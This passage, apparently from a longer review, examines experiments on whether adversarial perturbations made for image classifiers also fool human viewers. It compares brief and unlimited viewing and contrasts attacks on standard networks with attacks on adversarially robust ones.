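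The closest thing to a replication is in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025). Fort attacked a classifier that processes each image at several resolutions and combines the predictions of many layers of a network. The images came from CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and the perturbations were limited to the usual 8/255. In November 2024, Fort showed two of the attacked images to a lecture audience at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, with a short list of classes to choose from. Most people mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the classifier had.

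This is independent evidence that a perturbation of 8/255 can change what people see outside a brief laboratory display. It does not show how often that happens. Fort chose the two pictures, the short list removed most other answers, and people in an audience can influence one another. Fort writes that successful attacks on this classifier affected people in similar ways "not infrequently", but gives no count.

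Most of Fort's note concerns a programming error in another team's attack. The changes were meant to stay within 8/255, but the program measured that limit from the previous round's altered image instead of the original, so they could grow to 160/255 over 20 rounds. Pictures attacked this way would fool people simply because the changes were so large, so anyone repeating the Livermore experiment should measure the perturbation in the final images.

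An untimed experiment with a different attack found people much harder to fool. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people sorted photographs overlaid with geometric masks into ten classes, and their accuracy stayed above 93% at every difficulty level. The photographs came from ImageNette, a set of ten visually distinct classes, with 25 images per level. A mask covers part of an object but leaves the rest intact, whereas AutoAttack can alter every pixel of a horse's head. The result does not contradict the Livermore study, but it shows that some attacks that fool networks rarely fool people who have unlimited time to look.

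The most careful recent experiment of this general kind addresses a different question. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make pictures that two robust networks would classify differently, each with high confidence, and asked participants to choose between the two labels. They recruited outside participants online, gave them practice trials and attention checks, and repeated some images to see whether their answers were consistent. After four of the 64 people were excluded, the remaining 60 judged 1,008 images without a time limit, and ten people saw each image.

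On images built to make two networks give opposite answers, each of the four networks matched individual people's choices about half the time. The majority answer of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time. The networks' result is weaker evidence against them than it may seem, because their average had to be 50%. A person who must pick one of two opposite answers always agrees with exactly one of the two networks. The test could only have shown that one network was closer to people than the others, and none stood out.

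Seventeen other robust networks provide a fairer test because they weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were new ones made by a generator without a perturbation budget, so these results can't confirm or refute the 90% estimate. But they are a reason to be careful about drawing broad conclusions from the 280 deceptive images, since a robust network can make some of the same mistakes as people and still have different boundaries between classes.

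Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli still treat human immunity as settled. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), they write that "the perturbations that fool neural networks do *not* fool humans". They analyse the geometry of networks' classes on CIFAR-10 under the same 8/255 budget, but do not test how people classify attacked images. Fort had previously shown the EPFL audience the two altered pictures.

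A proper replication would be inexpensive. The experimenters would need to recruit strangers, hide the scores, show each person only one version of each photograph, and include the 7,371 images that the Livermore raters never saw. At 200 images per person, as in CIFAR-10H, 500 people could give ten labels to every attacked image in the test set. Paying them would cost $750 at the rate Peterson and colleagues used in 2019, or about $1,500 at Reznik and colleagues' rate of $12 an hour. A noise control of the same size would double the cost.

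## Brief exposure compared with unlimited viewing

Before the Livermore study, the main evidence that adversarial perturbations affect people came from experiments in which people saw each image for only a fraction of a second. Many researchers concluded that people share some of the networks' errors when viewing time is brief, but not when it is unlimited. The brief-exposure experiments were carefully controlled, but very little data supported the claim about unlimited viewing, and later untimed experiments support it only in part.

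### A picture for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to build attacks that would carry over from networks to people. They took photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 narrow classes, and merged some of those classes into six familiar ones, grouped in pairs: dog and cat, spider and snake, broccoli and cabbage. Each session used one pair, so participants always chose between two answers.

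The team attacked ten networks at once because nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain. They hoped that a perturbation that fooled all ten would exploit something people also respond to. They put a simulated retina in front of each network, which blurred pictures more towards the edges, as the eye does, so that the attack could not rely on detail invisible to a person looking at the centre of the screen. The attack could change each colour value by up to 32 levels out of 255, four times the CIFAR-10 limit, which produced speckle that people could see. For the main comparison, the team kept only attacked pictures that fooled all ten networks.

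Thirty-eight people took part. In each trial they looked at a cross, then saw a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten random high-contrast patterns shown for 20 milliseconds each. These patterns, called masks, cut short the brain's processing of the picture. Participants then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons.

The team showed the pictures briefly for two reasons. With unlimited time, people would get nearly every picture right, so a small effect would be unlikely to show up as extra mistakes. The team also expected short exposure to limit feedback, the signals that later stages of visual processing send back to earlier ones. The attacked networks had no feedback, so people with limited viewing time should resemble them more closely.

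### The flipped and "false" pictures

Participants saw four kinds of picture:

| Condition | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | A cat, unperturbed | How many mistakes come from haste alone |
| Attacked | The cat, perturbed towards "dog" | Whether the attack adds mistakes |
| Flipped | The cat, with the same perturbation turned upside down | Whether any speckle of this kind would add as many |
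| False | An airplane, perturbed towards "dog", with only "cat" and "dog" as answers | Whether the attack steers people towards its target |

A flipped perturbation has the same strength and texture as the original but no longer lines up with the image. Flipped perturbations changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers from two networks that were not used to create the attack. The unflipped perturbations succeeded against the same two networks 57% to 89% of the time.

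People made more mistakes on attacked pictures than on clean or flipped ones. The difference between attacked and flipped pictures was clear for pets and vegetables, and borderline for spiders and snakes. Only 61 of 91 people did worse on attacked pictures than on flipped ones, counting each person once for every pair of classes they worked on. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed these data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and estimated that the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control.

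Veerabadran and colleagues point out a weakness in the flipped control. A perturbation that lines up with the cat may cover its ears and whiskers, while the flipped version covers the carpet. People would then make more mistakes on the attacked picture even if nothing in it looked like a dog.

The "false" condition controls for image damage because both answers are wrong, and damage to a picture of an airplane is no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat". The team used a slightly larger perturbation budget of 40 levels and accepted pictures that fooled at least seven of the ten networks. People chose the attack's target more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, and most often for spiders and snakes. The preference was statistically clear only among their faster answers. The perturbations therefore gave people some information about the target class. But people could not answer "airplane",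 so the result does not show that they mistook the airplane for a dog.

### Thin evidence about people with more time

Elsayed and colleagues wrote that their perturbations were generally too small to change a person's answer when viewing time was unlimited. They invited readers to check this by looking at the printed pictures. Their only measurement of this was an email survey after the experiment, in which 13 participants judged a single picture, a spider that people had often mistaken for a snake when they saw it briefly. They presented the answers as evidence that the illusion goes away with more viewing time.

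The team stressed that typical pictures did not fool people who had unlimited time to look, but the paper's supplement contains an exception. A photograph of a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog resembled a dog after the attack, even on long inspection, and a perturbation budget of 8 levels was enough to push it noticeably in that direction. The team did not use this picture in the experiment, and one picture can't support a general claim. Still, it suggests that time offers less protection when a picture starts out close to the boundary between two classes, as many CIFAR-10 pictures probably do at 32 by 32 pixels.

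Elsayed and colleagues also partly assumed that people with unlimited viewing time would not be fooled. To count an answer given after brief exposure as a mistake, they needed a correct answer, and they used the class that people gave to the clean image. They justified this by noting that people with unlimited time still saw that class in the perturbed image. If a perturbation changed those people's answers too, it would be hard to tell whether it had fooled them or turned the image into an example of another class. The researchers acknowledged that studying people with unlimited time would require a better source of truth than human labels.

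### Cats and dogs without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, later repeated the cat and dog test online with 50 people and no time limit. Participants mislabelled 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of the flipped controls.

With unlimited time, people classified 86.5% of the attacked pictures correctly, which agrees with the earlier statement that attacks "generally" don't fool them. But the attack still raised their error rate by half, or 4.6 percentage points. That increase is within the range of 4 to 9 points measured under brief exposure, so removing the time limit did not obviously remove the effect.

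The comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in other ways. One took place in a laboratory with three pairs of classes, and the other took place online with one pair. Careless clicking probably accounts for some of the 8.9% error rate, which is high for telling cats from dogs with unlimited time. But carelessness should affect attacked and flipped pictures equally, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

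Veerabadran and colleagues interpreted the result differently. Since the attack still caused mistakes when people could study the picture, they accepted that it might partly work by hiding important features, which a perturbation of 32 levels is large enough to do. When they asked people to classify single pictures with perturbations of up to 16 levels, they found relatively few errors and concluded that the apparent class had not changed.

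### Two versions of the same picture

The team needed a more sensitive test for smaller perturbations. They let people view two versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they liked, and asked which looked more like a particular class. Both versions contained the same vase or omelette and differed only in their perturbations, so people could not choose between them based on the object itself.

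The team ran this test in three forms, with 389, 396 and 389 people and budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels:

- In the first, people might see two versions of a cat, one perturbed to look more like a cat to networks and the other less. They had to pick the more cat-like one. They chose as the networks would about 54% of the time, but they could have been responding to a sharper or blurrier picture.
- In the second, one version of a picture was perturbed towards a class it did not belong to. The other carried the same perturbation flipped from left to right. People chose the attacked version about 56% of the time. An attacked picture can look more distorted than its control, but a further experiment suggested that people were not choosing on that basis.
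- In the third, the attack pushed one version towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck". The question alternated between "more cat-like" and "more truck-like", so a general liking for one of the pictures would have cancelled out. People again chose the networks' answer about 56% of the time.

The bias grew with the budget but was already present at a budget of 2 levels. At that budget, people in the third experiment agreed with the attack on 52% of trials, while a network that the team had not used to build the attack agreed on 85.3%.

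These results are good evidence that people are sensitive to adversarial perturbations even with unlimited time, but not that the perturbations change what people see. People still saw the original object clearly. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, explain that neither of the two pictures participants chose between looked anything like a cat, and that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

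### Why a bias of six points rarely changes a label

A simple model of perceptual choice shows how small these effects are. Suppose that each picture gives a person an impression of how cat-like it is, and that this impression varies at random from one viewing to the next. A perturbation raises the average impression by d, measured in standard deviations of the random variation. When a person compares two otherwise identical pictures, the chance of choosing the perturbed one is:

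$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the √2 appears because both impressions vary. A preference of 56% corresponds to a d of about 0.21.

In an ordinary classification task such as CIFAR-10, a perturbation changes the label a person chooses only if it outweighs the evidence for the real object. If a person would mistake the clean picture for a cat only 1% of the time, a shift of 0.21 raises the figure to about 1.7%. The paired test can detect this shift because it removes the competing evidence.

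The same reasoning helps to explain why effects are easier to find under brief exposure. In the untimed cat and dog test, the rise from 8.9% to 13.5% corresponds to a shift of about 0.24. The extra mistakes that such a shift causes depend on how often people would have been wrong anyway:

| Error rate without the attack | Error rate after a shift of 0.24 | Extra mistakes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 0.9 |
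| 10% | 15.0% | 5.0 |
| 20% | 27.5% | 7.5 |
| 30% | 39.0% | 9.0 |

If haste alone made people wrong on 10% to 30% of pictures, an unchanged perturbation effect would add 5 to 9 percentage points, close to the range measured under brief exposure. Short viewing may therefore amplify the effect mainly by making people uncertain and so easier to influence, which is one of the reasons Elsayed and colleagues gave for using brief exposure. The model is crude, since it treats careless clicks as perceptual errors and mixes different groups of people, but it shows that the two experiments are compatible with a perturbation effect that doesn't weaken with longer viewing.

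### How the answers on offer create agreement

Even with unlimited viewing time, people can seem to agree with networks because of the answer options they are given. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments on images that networks misclassify. In most of the experiments, participants guessed which label a machine had given each image. Many of the images were "fooling" images, abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects.

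People who chose between the network's label and a random one for 48 of these patterns picked the network's label 74% of the time. When participants had all 48 labels to choose from and were asked only what the image was, 90% of them agreed with the network more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people's intuitions are a surprisingly good guide to networks' errors.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. The 90% figure is the share of participants counted as agreeing with the network. Someone guessing at random among the 48 labels would match the network on about one of the 48 images, so participants with two or more matches were counted as agreeing, as were half of those with exactly one. By this method, about 45% of people guessing at random would be counted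 as agreeing. Participants matched the network on about 10% of images, compared with 2% expected by chance. None of the 335 people in the two versions of this experiment matched it on a majority of images.

Dujmović and colleagues then showed people ten of the patterns with four labels each, varying the three alternatives to the network's label. When the alternatives were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives shared obvious features with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, a network choosing from 1,000 labels classified a glowing orange curve as a volcano with more than 99% confidence. "Volcano" is an easy choice when the alternatives are unrelated to the image, but a much harder one when they are a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

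Attacks on handwritten digits show even more directly how the answer options affect results. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports a test in which 349 online participants each looked at three original or attacked digits and said whether they saw a digit, and if so which one. They could still recognise the overwhelming majority of attacked digits. Zhou and Firestone took 100 attacked digits from the same paper and asked people which label the network had given each one, with the original digit excluded from the options. In this test, 89% of people chose the network's label more often than chance, but Dujmović and colleagues calculated that people matched it on only 16% of trials, against 11% for guessing. People could read a digit correctly and still detect a faint resemblance to another one when the experimenters ruled out the correct answer.

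Zhou and Firestone distinguished between what an image looks like and what a viewer believes it is, as when someone sees a cloud that looks like a dog without believing that it is one. When a network or a person in a forced-choice experiment must pick a label, the answer doesn't show this difference.

The Livermore raters could always choose the original class, so their errors are stronger evidence than a preference between two wrong answers. But they had to pick one of ten classes, without the "cannot tell" button that Borji gave participants. Someone who sees only a blurred four-legged shape will guess an animal, and the network's wrong answer may also be an animal. If three people each guess at random among three plausible wrong classes, one of which is the network's answer, at least two will match the network on 26% of pictures, compared with 3% if they guess among all nine wrong classes.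 Some of the images counted as deceptive in the study may therefore be ambiguous pictures with few plausible answers.

### Other untimed tests

Suggesting the answer can also inflate agreement. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) showed online workers ImageNet photographs that had been attacked, together with the network's wrong label, and asked whether the label was relevant. The workers accepted it for 22% of the pictures. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, and a worker can accept a second label without rejecting the first, so this figure may overstate how often the attack fools people who have unlimited time to look. In one example, an attack changed a network's answer from "jeep" to "ambulance" by shifting its attention to a red cross that was already in the photograph.

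The attack need not be the reason workers agreed with the network's wrong answers, because they also agreed with many of its mistakes on unaltered pictures. When the same network misclassified clean photographs, at least four out of five workers accepted its answer in 58% of cases. They were much less willing to accept mistakes caused by an attack.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* includes a geometric-mask test in which six people stayed above 93% accuracy. The test involved no suggested answer. At the strongest setting, the overlaid shapes were about half opaque, and even the best networks in the comparison misclassified about 13% of the pictures. These masks are much more visible than an 8-level perturbation, yet they had little effect on people's accuracy. The visibility of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether it will mislead someone. The researchers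 chose the pattern because it caused the most errors in some networks, but they did not compute it from a network's gradients or fit it to each photograph, so it could not redraw a fox's ears as those of another animal.

### Does feedback in the brain protect people?

Elsayed and colleagues proposed that people who have time to look resist attacks because of feedback in the brain. Visual signals first pass forward through a series of brain areas, from ones that respond to edges to ones that respond to whole objects. This first pass is fast. According to *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis*, primates can classify an object in less than 150 milliseconds. The visual cortex also has many feedback connections, which run in the opposite direction and may outnumber the forward ones.

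Feedback from later to earlier visual areas could correct mistakes made in the first pass. Suppose misleading texture around a cat's head leads to a first answer of "dog". Later areas could send back a prediction of a dog's muzzle, and earlier areas could compare it with the edges actually present. If they don't match, the brain can revise its answer. A mask interrupts this exchange by replacing the picture before the comparison is complete. An attack computed on a network without feedback would then cause an error in the first pass, but feedback would correct it if the picture stayed visible.

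Experiments on networks make this plausible. *Predify* (2021) added feedback connections to two existing networks and made them more robust to both natural and adversarial noise. *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (2020) reports a similar gain, including on CIFAR-10 when it combined feedback with adversarial training. These results show that feedback can help a machine, but not that feedback is what protects people. Some of the gain may also be illusory, since feedback loops can hinder an attack without making the network more robust.

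Brief exposure is also an imperfect way to switch feedback off. Signals can return to the preceding brain area in as little as 10 milliseconds, according to *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*. In *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks*, people identified objects in rapid sequences of pictures, and a model with some feedback matched their answers best even at the fastest rate. A person who sees a picture for 63 milliseconds therefore has less feedback than usual, but probably still has some.

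Extra viewing time helps people recognise difficult images, whether or not the images have been adversarially perturbed. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) studied minimal images, which are fragments of photographs so small that people can only just recognise them. Recognition rose from 32% at 200 milliseconds to 46% at 500, and was higher with unlimited time than at two seconds. CIFAR-10 images are also near the limit of recognition, so people probably need more than a glance at them. If people make fewer mistakes on perturbed images when given longer, this may reflect the general benefit of extra time rather than a defence against the perturbations.

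### Or do the attacks transfer poorly?

Elsayed and colleagues also offered an alternative explanation, that people with unlimited viewing time may be highly vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, but not to the ones that current methods produce. An attack computed on a network without feedback connections exploits that network's weaknesses. People who see an image only briefly share a few of those weaknesses, but people with more time may have different ones. On this view, people with unlimited time seemed immune only because the experiments used attacks computed on networks, as nobody could compute an attack directly on people.

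Veerabadran and colleagues list several other differences between people and networks that could make attacks transfer poorly. People learn from richer experience than a set of photographs, use vision for much more than naming objects, and perceive scenes in three dimensions. These differences may explain why people respond so much less to attacks than networks do, but they can't by themselves explain a difference between brief and unlimited viewing, because a person has the same experience and goals in both.

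The two explanations lead to different predictions for unlimited viewing. If feedback gives general protection, people should resist attacks built on any network. If the attacks merely transfer poorly to people, a network whose errors are closer to human ones should produce attacks that still fool them. The Livermore result counts against general protection, since its raters mislabelled many attacked pictures with no time limit. It doesn't show why the earlier attacks were weaker, because the study changed the network, the picture size and the number of possible answers together.

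A direct test would show the same people the same attacked and flipped pictures, first briefly and then without a time limit. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) used this design for photographs of objects at odd angles. Each person saw a set of pictures briefly, each followed by a mask of visual noise, and later saw the same set without a limit. With attacked pictures, researchers would need to compare the shift in perception as well as the number of mistakes. If extra time reduced errors but left the shift at 0.24, brief exposure would only magnify the shift's effect on errors. If the shift itself shrank, extra time would give people some specific protection against the attack. Removing the mask while keeping the exposure short would help show whether feedback was responsible.

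Such a test would not need very long viewing times, since people usually respond quickly even when they have no time limit. In the unusual-poses experiment, they took 2.0 seconds on average. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) gives typical response times of one to two seconds for the CIFAR-10H labels, including the time to find and click the right word. In practice, the test would therefore compare 63 milliseconds with one or two seconds, with room for several exposure times in between.

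Veerabadran and colleagues kept viewing time unlimited and changed only the attacked network. They compared convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring patches, with self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of it directly. They attacked the same photograph with each type, using a budget of 16 levels, and asked 396 people which version looked more like the target class. People chose the versions from the self-attention networks clearly more often. Those perturbations contained stronger edges, and people's choices tended to follow the edges.

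Viewing time was the same for both versions, so it cannot explain the preference. Neither type of network had feedback like the brain's, yet one produced perturbations that people found more meaningful. This supports the idea that the strength of an attack's effect on people with unlimited viewing time depends on which features the attacked network has learned. However, people only chose between two altered pictures, and the experiment did not test whether either type of network could produce an attack strong enough to change the label.

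## Why attacks on robust networks change what people see

The appearance of an attacked picture depends on the features the attacked network relies on. Veerabadran and colleagues saw a modest effect of this kind when they compared two types of standard network. Attacking a robust network instead of a standard one makes a much bigger difference. With the same photographs and perturbation budget, people barely react to the attack on a standard network, while the attack on a robust network makes most of them name a different animal.

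### Features that survive an attack

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced adversarial examples to "non-robust features". These are patterns in photographs that help predict the label but mean nothing to people, and a small perturbation can reverse them.

Suppose that dog pictures score 3 levels above average on some fine pattern of pixels, and horse pictures score 3 levels below. Noise hides this difference on any single pixel, but a network can get a reliable clue by averaging over thousands of them. An attack with a budget of 8 levels can shift each of those pixels the other way, turning +3 into −5. The clue then points to "horse", while a person sees a dog with slight speckle.

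For two classes, with y = +1 for dogs and −1 for horses, a feature f is useful if the first of these conditions holds, and robust if the second holds too:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in S}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

The fine pattern is useful, with an average of 3, but not robust, because the attack lowers the average to −5. A contrast of 40 levels between a dark muzzle and pale grass is both useful and robust. The attack can lighten the muzzle and darken the grass, but this reduces the contrast by only 16 levels, to 24.

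Adversarial training keeps the label "dog" on the attacked picture, so a network that relied on the fine pattern would keep getting these pictures wrong. Training therefore makes the network rely less on that pattern and more on stronger differences in edges, texture and colour. An attack has to alter those differences to change the network's answer, and a change of 8 levels is enough only where they are already weak. Although this procedure doesn't take human vision into account, people can't see very faint patterns and also depend on the stronger differences, so an attack on a robust network is likely to change something they use.

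Ilyas and colleagues supported their account by building new training sets. According to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), they made one set by perturbing each picture towards another class and labelling it as that class. Most of these labels would look wrong to a person, since only the non-robust features matched them, but networks trained on the set could still classify ordinary pictures. Another set contained only robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a network with some resistance to attack.

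Later work has qualified this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the faint patterns are as useful as natural features because, if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some attacks use no features of the data and instead exploit weaknesses in one set of weights. There would be no reason to expect such an attack to affect a person, or even another network.

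*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests instead that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, even attacks on standard networks should contain faint traces of their target class. This would fit the small biases that Elsayed, Veerabadran and their colleagues measured.

Besides robust training, designing attacks to work from several viewpoints may make them more meaningful to people. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that perturbations designed this way looked more like their target. For example, an image of a cat altered to pass as a computer from many angles had gained computer-like features. A pattern that must survive rotation and rescaling can't depend on the exact values of scattered pixels.

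### Nine kinds of animal and four networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran the clearest test of this idea on people, reported in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They used ImageNet photographs of nine kinds of animal: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. They attacked four versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network design, which differed only in their training. One was a standard network, and the other three were robust networks trained on perturbations with a Euclidean length (ℓ2 norm) of up to 1, 3 and 10 respectively.

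Each photograph measured 224 by 224 pixels, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The attack, a form of PGD, steered the network either away from the correct class or towards a chosen one. The main results concern perturbations limited to a length of 30 or less. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and the team estimated that random noise of length 30 or less does not stop people recognising objects.

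The team recruited 119 people online. In each trial, a picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen with no masking pattern for another 200. Nine buttons then appeared, and people could take as long as they liked to choose one. Each session mixed 100 test pictures with ten unaltered photographs and ten images of a blue circle or triangle. The team used the answers to the shapes to estimate how often each person responded at random, and corrected the results for this.

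At a budget of 30, perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 3 changed what people saw so much that about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original class. Perturbations of the same size from the standard network had very little effect. Both attacks started from the same photographs, and people had the same viewing time and the same nine buttons, so the difference must come from the attacked network.

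The targeted attacks show that hiding the original object doesn't fully explain why people change their answers. When an attack on a robust network aimed at a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, against about 11% for guessing. Mixing in a photograph of the target class within the same perturbation budget did no better than leaving the picture alone. Perturbations from the standard network didn't steer people towards the target either.

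The targeted attack also worked on pictures from other sources. People chose the target 51% of the time for other photographs of the same animals, and 55% for miscellaneous pictures from the internet. When the attack started from random noise, they chose the target 70% of the time, although the results for some classes often looked unconvincing. The 70% may partly reflect the lack of competing evidence, since a viewer who sees a few frog-like traces in noise has little reason to choose any other answer.

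A budget of 30 is large. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that a budget above about 20 is enough to fool people by pasting in an object, without using a network. If two photographs are typically 130 apart, a budget of 30 is enough to replace about 5% of a picture, a square of roughly 52 by 52 pixels, which could hold a small but recognisable bird. The blending test doesn't address this, because it spread the second photograph over the whole picture. Pasting makes a large effect at 30 less surprising than the word "small" suggests, but it would not explain why the standard network's perturbations failed at the same budget.

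People were still less sensitive than networks. To compare them fairly, Gaziv and colleagues trained a second network of the same type from a different random start and showed it pictures designed to fool the first, so that neither the second network nor the people were the direct target. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as the second network.

Attacking a more robust network did not always affect people more. Attacks on the network trained with a budget of 3 had stronger effects on people than attacks on the one trained with 1, but attacks on the one trained with 10 disrupted people's answers less than attacks of the same size on the one trained with 3. In targeted attacks, people began choosing the target more than 10% of the time at an attack budget of 9 for the network trained with 3, and 11 for the one trained with 10.

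### Comparing perturbations of different sizes

These budgets can't be compared directly with the 8/255 used on CIFAR-10. One limits the length of the whole perturbation, the other the change to each value. A common scale is the root-mean-square change per colour value, in levels out of 255:

$$r = 255 \times \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}{\sqrt{D}}$$

D is the number of values in the picture, which is 150,528 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. A length of 30 gives r ≈ 19.7 levels. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels gives r = 8 if the attack changes every value by the full 8 levels, and less otherwise.

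The average change per value stays at 8 levels whatever the picture size, but the maximum length of a perturbation grows as the picture is enlarged. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image to 224 by 224 copies every pixel 49 times, which raises that maximum sevenfold, from 1.74 to 12.2. The Livermore budget is therefore about 12 on the scale that Gaziv and colleagues used, well below their 30.

| Study | Attacked network | Picture | Strength (r) | Viewing time | Answers | Effect on people |
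|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Ten standard networks together | Large photograph | Up to 32 | 63 or 71 ms, then masks | 2 | Error rate 4 to 9 points above the flipped control |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, cats and dogs | Standard networks | Large photograph | Up to 32 | Unlimited | 2 | 13.5% errors, against 8.9% for the flipped control |
| Gaziv and colleagues | One standard network | 224 × 224 | 20 | 200 ms, no mask | 9 | Very little |
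| Gaziv and colleagues | One robust network | 224 × 224 | 20 | 200 ms, no mask | 9 | About 90% of answers leave the original class |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | One robust network | 32 × 32 | Up to 8 | Unlimited | 10 | Accuracy 25% lower than on clean versions of images that fooled the network |

The effect on people varied with the type of network attacked, not with the strength of the perturbation. Elsayed and colleagues used stronger perturbations against standard networks than Gaziv and colleagues used against robust networks, but the stronger ones had a far smaller effect. The weakest perturbations in the table, those on CIFAR-10, caused many more mistakes than the 32-level perturbations in the cat and dog test, and people had unlimited time in both tests.

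Viewing time doesn't explain why some attacks affect people more than others either. Under both brief and unlimited viewing, attacks on standard networks had small effects and attacks on robust networks had large ones. Gaziv and colleagues also varied the exposure from 100 to 800 milliseconds and found that it made little difference. Even 800 milliseconds is shorter than unlimited viewing, in which people usually take one or two seconds to name a picture. But if extra time protected people, an eightfold increase should have weakened the effect at least slightly. No mask followed the pictures, so the brain could also keep processing each one after it disappeared.

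The number of available answers could explain part of the contrast. Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement between people and networks depends on which answers people can choose from. A test with two answers can also miss a change in how people would label an image. If an attacked image of a cat looks like a frog, a person who can answer only "cat" or "dog" will probably say "cat", and the experimenter will record no mistake. A test with nine answers would reveal the change. But the standard network's perturbations had little effect even with nine answers, so the number of answers can't be the main reason for the contrast.

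Only Gaziv and colleagues changed the attacked network while keeping everything else the same. The other rows of the table differ from each other in several ways at once, and the difference in picture size is the most troublesome. Nobody has asked people to label the Livermore study's CIFAR-10 images after an equally strong attack on a standard network, so the study's result alone doesn't show that the network's robustness mattered.

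It is also unclear how often a robust-network perturbation of 8 levels would change people's answers about a large photograph. Targeted attacks on the network trained at 3 reached the 10% threshold at a budget of 9, or about 6 levels, so low resolution may not be essential to the effect. In the Livermore study, the attack added mistakes on 5.6% or 6.6% of the test set, assuming that it didn't affect the images people never saw. These figures are similar in size to the 10% threshold, but they include any extra mistake, while the threshold covers only choices of a prescribed class.

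A Euclidean limit also lets an attack concentrate its changes in part of the picture. An attack that used its full length of 30 on one-sixteenth of the picture would typically change values there by about 79 levels, enough to redraw a face. The CIFAR-10 attack could never change a value by more than 8. When Gaziv and colleagues tried the ℓ∞ limit in targeted attacks, the pictures seemed on informal inspection to change about as much as under the Euclidean limit, though they looked slightly less clean. Networks trained on ℓ∞ perturbations produced significantly weaker targeted effects than those trained on Euclidean ones. The Livermore network was trained on ℓ∞ perturbations, so its training norm is unlikely to explain why people were fooled.

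The attack perturbations were also larger than the training perturbations in only one of the two studies. Gaziv and colleagues trained their most effective network against perturbations of length 3, or about 2 levels, and then attacked it at ten times that length. The Livermore team used 8 levels for both training and attack. Its attack failed on almost three-quarters of the images, and its raters saw only the images on which it succeeded, which presumably had weak evidence for their original class.

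An experiment could separate these factors by attacking a standard and a robust network at 8 levels, using 32 by 32 and 224 by 224 versions of the same photographs. People would choose among ten classes with no time limit. If the robust network's perturbations caused many more errors than the standard network's at both sizes, the network would be the cause. If both networks' perturbations fooled people only at 32 by 32, the cause would be resolution.

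### Coarse shapes and fine detail

Bartoldson and colleagues suggested that people and robust networks may share errors because they use overlapping spatial frequencies. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of light–dark cycles that fit across the picture. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry fine detail.

They cite as evidence *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023). Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted grey, low-contrast ImageNet photographs into 16 classes, and the people had unlimited time to answer. Each photograph had noise added in one narrow band of spatial frequencies. If noise in a band ruins recognition, the person or network must rely on that band.

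People depended on a band of frequencies one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. The networks' bands were two to six octaves wide and extended above and below the human one. Adversarial training widened them further, which made more robust networks sensitive to noise over a larger range of frequencies that people ignore.

Overlap in the frequencies that networks and people use is a weak explanation, because standard networks also use the frequencies that people use, yet attacks on them barely affect people. Adversarial training makes a network's frequency range less like that of people, but makes the attacks more effective on people. Robust networks must instead resemble people in the patterns they respond to within the shared frequencies, such as the outline of a muzzle.

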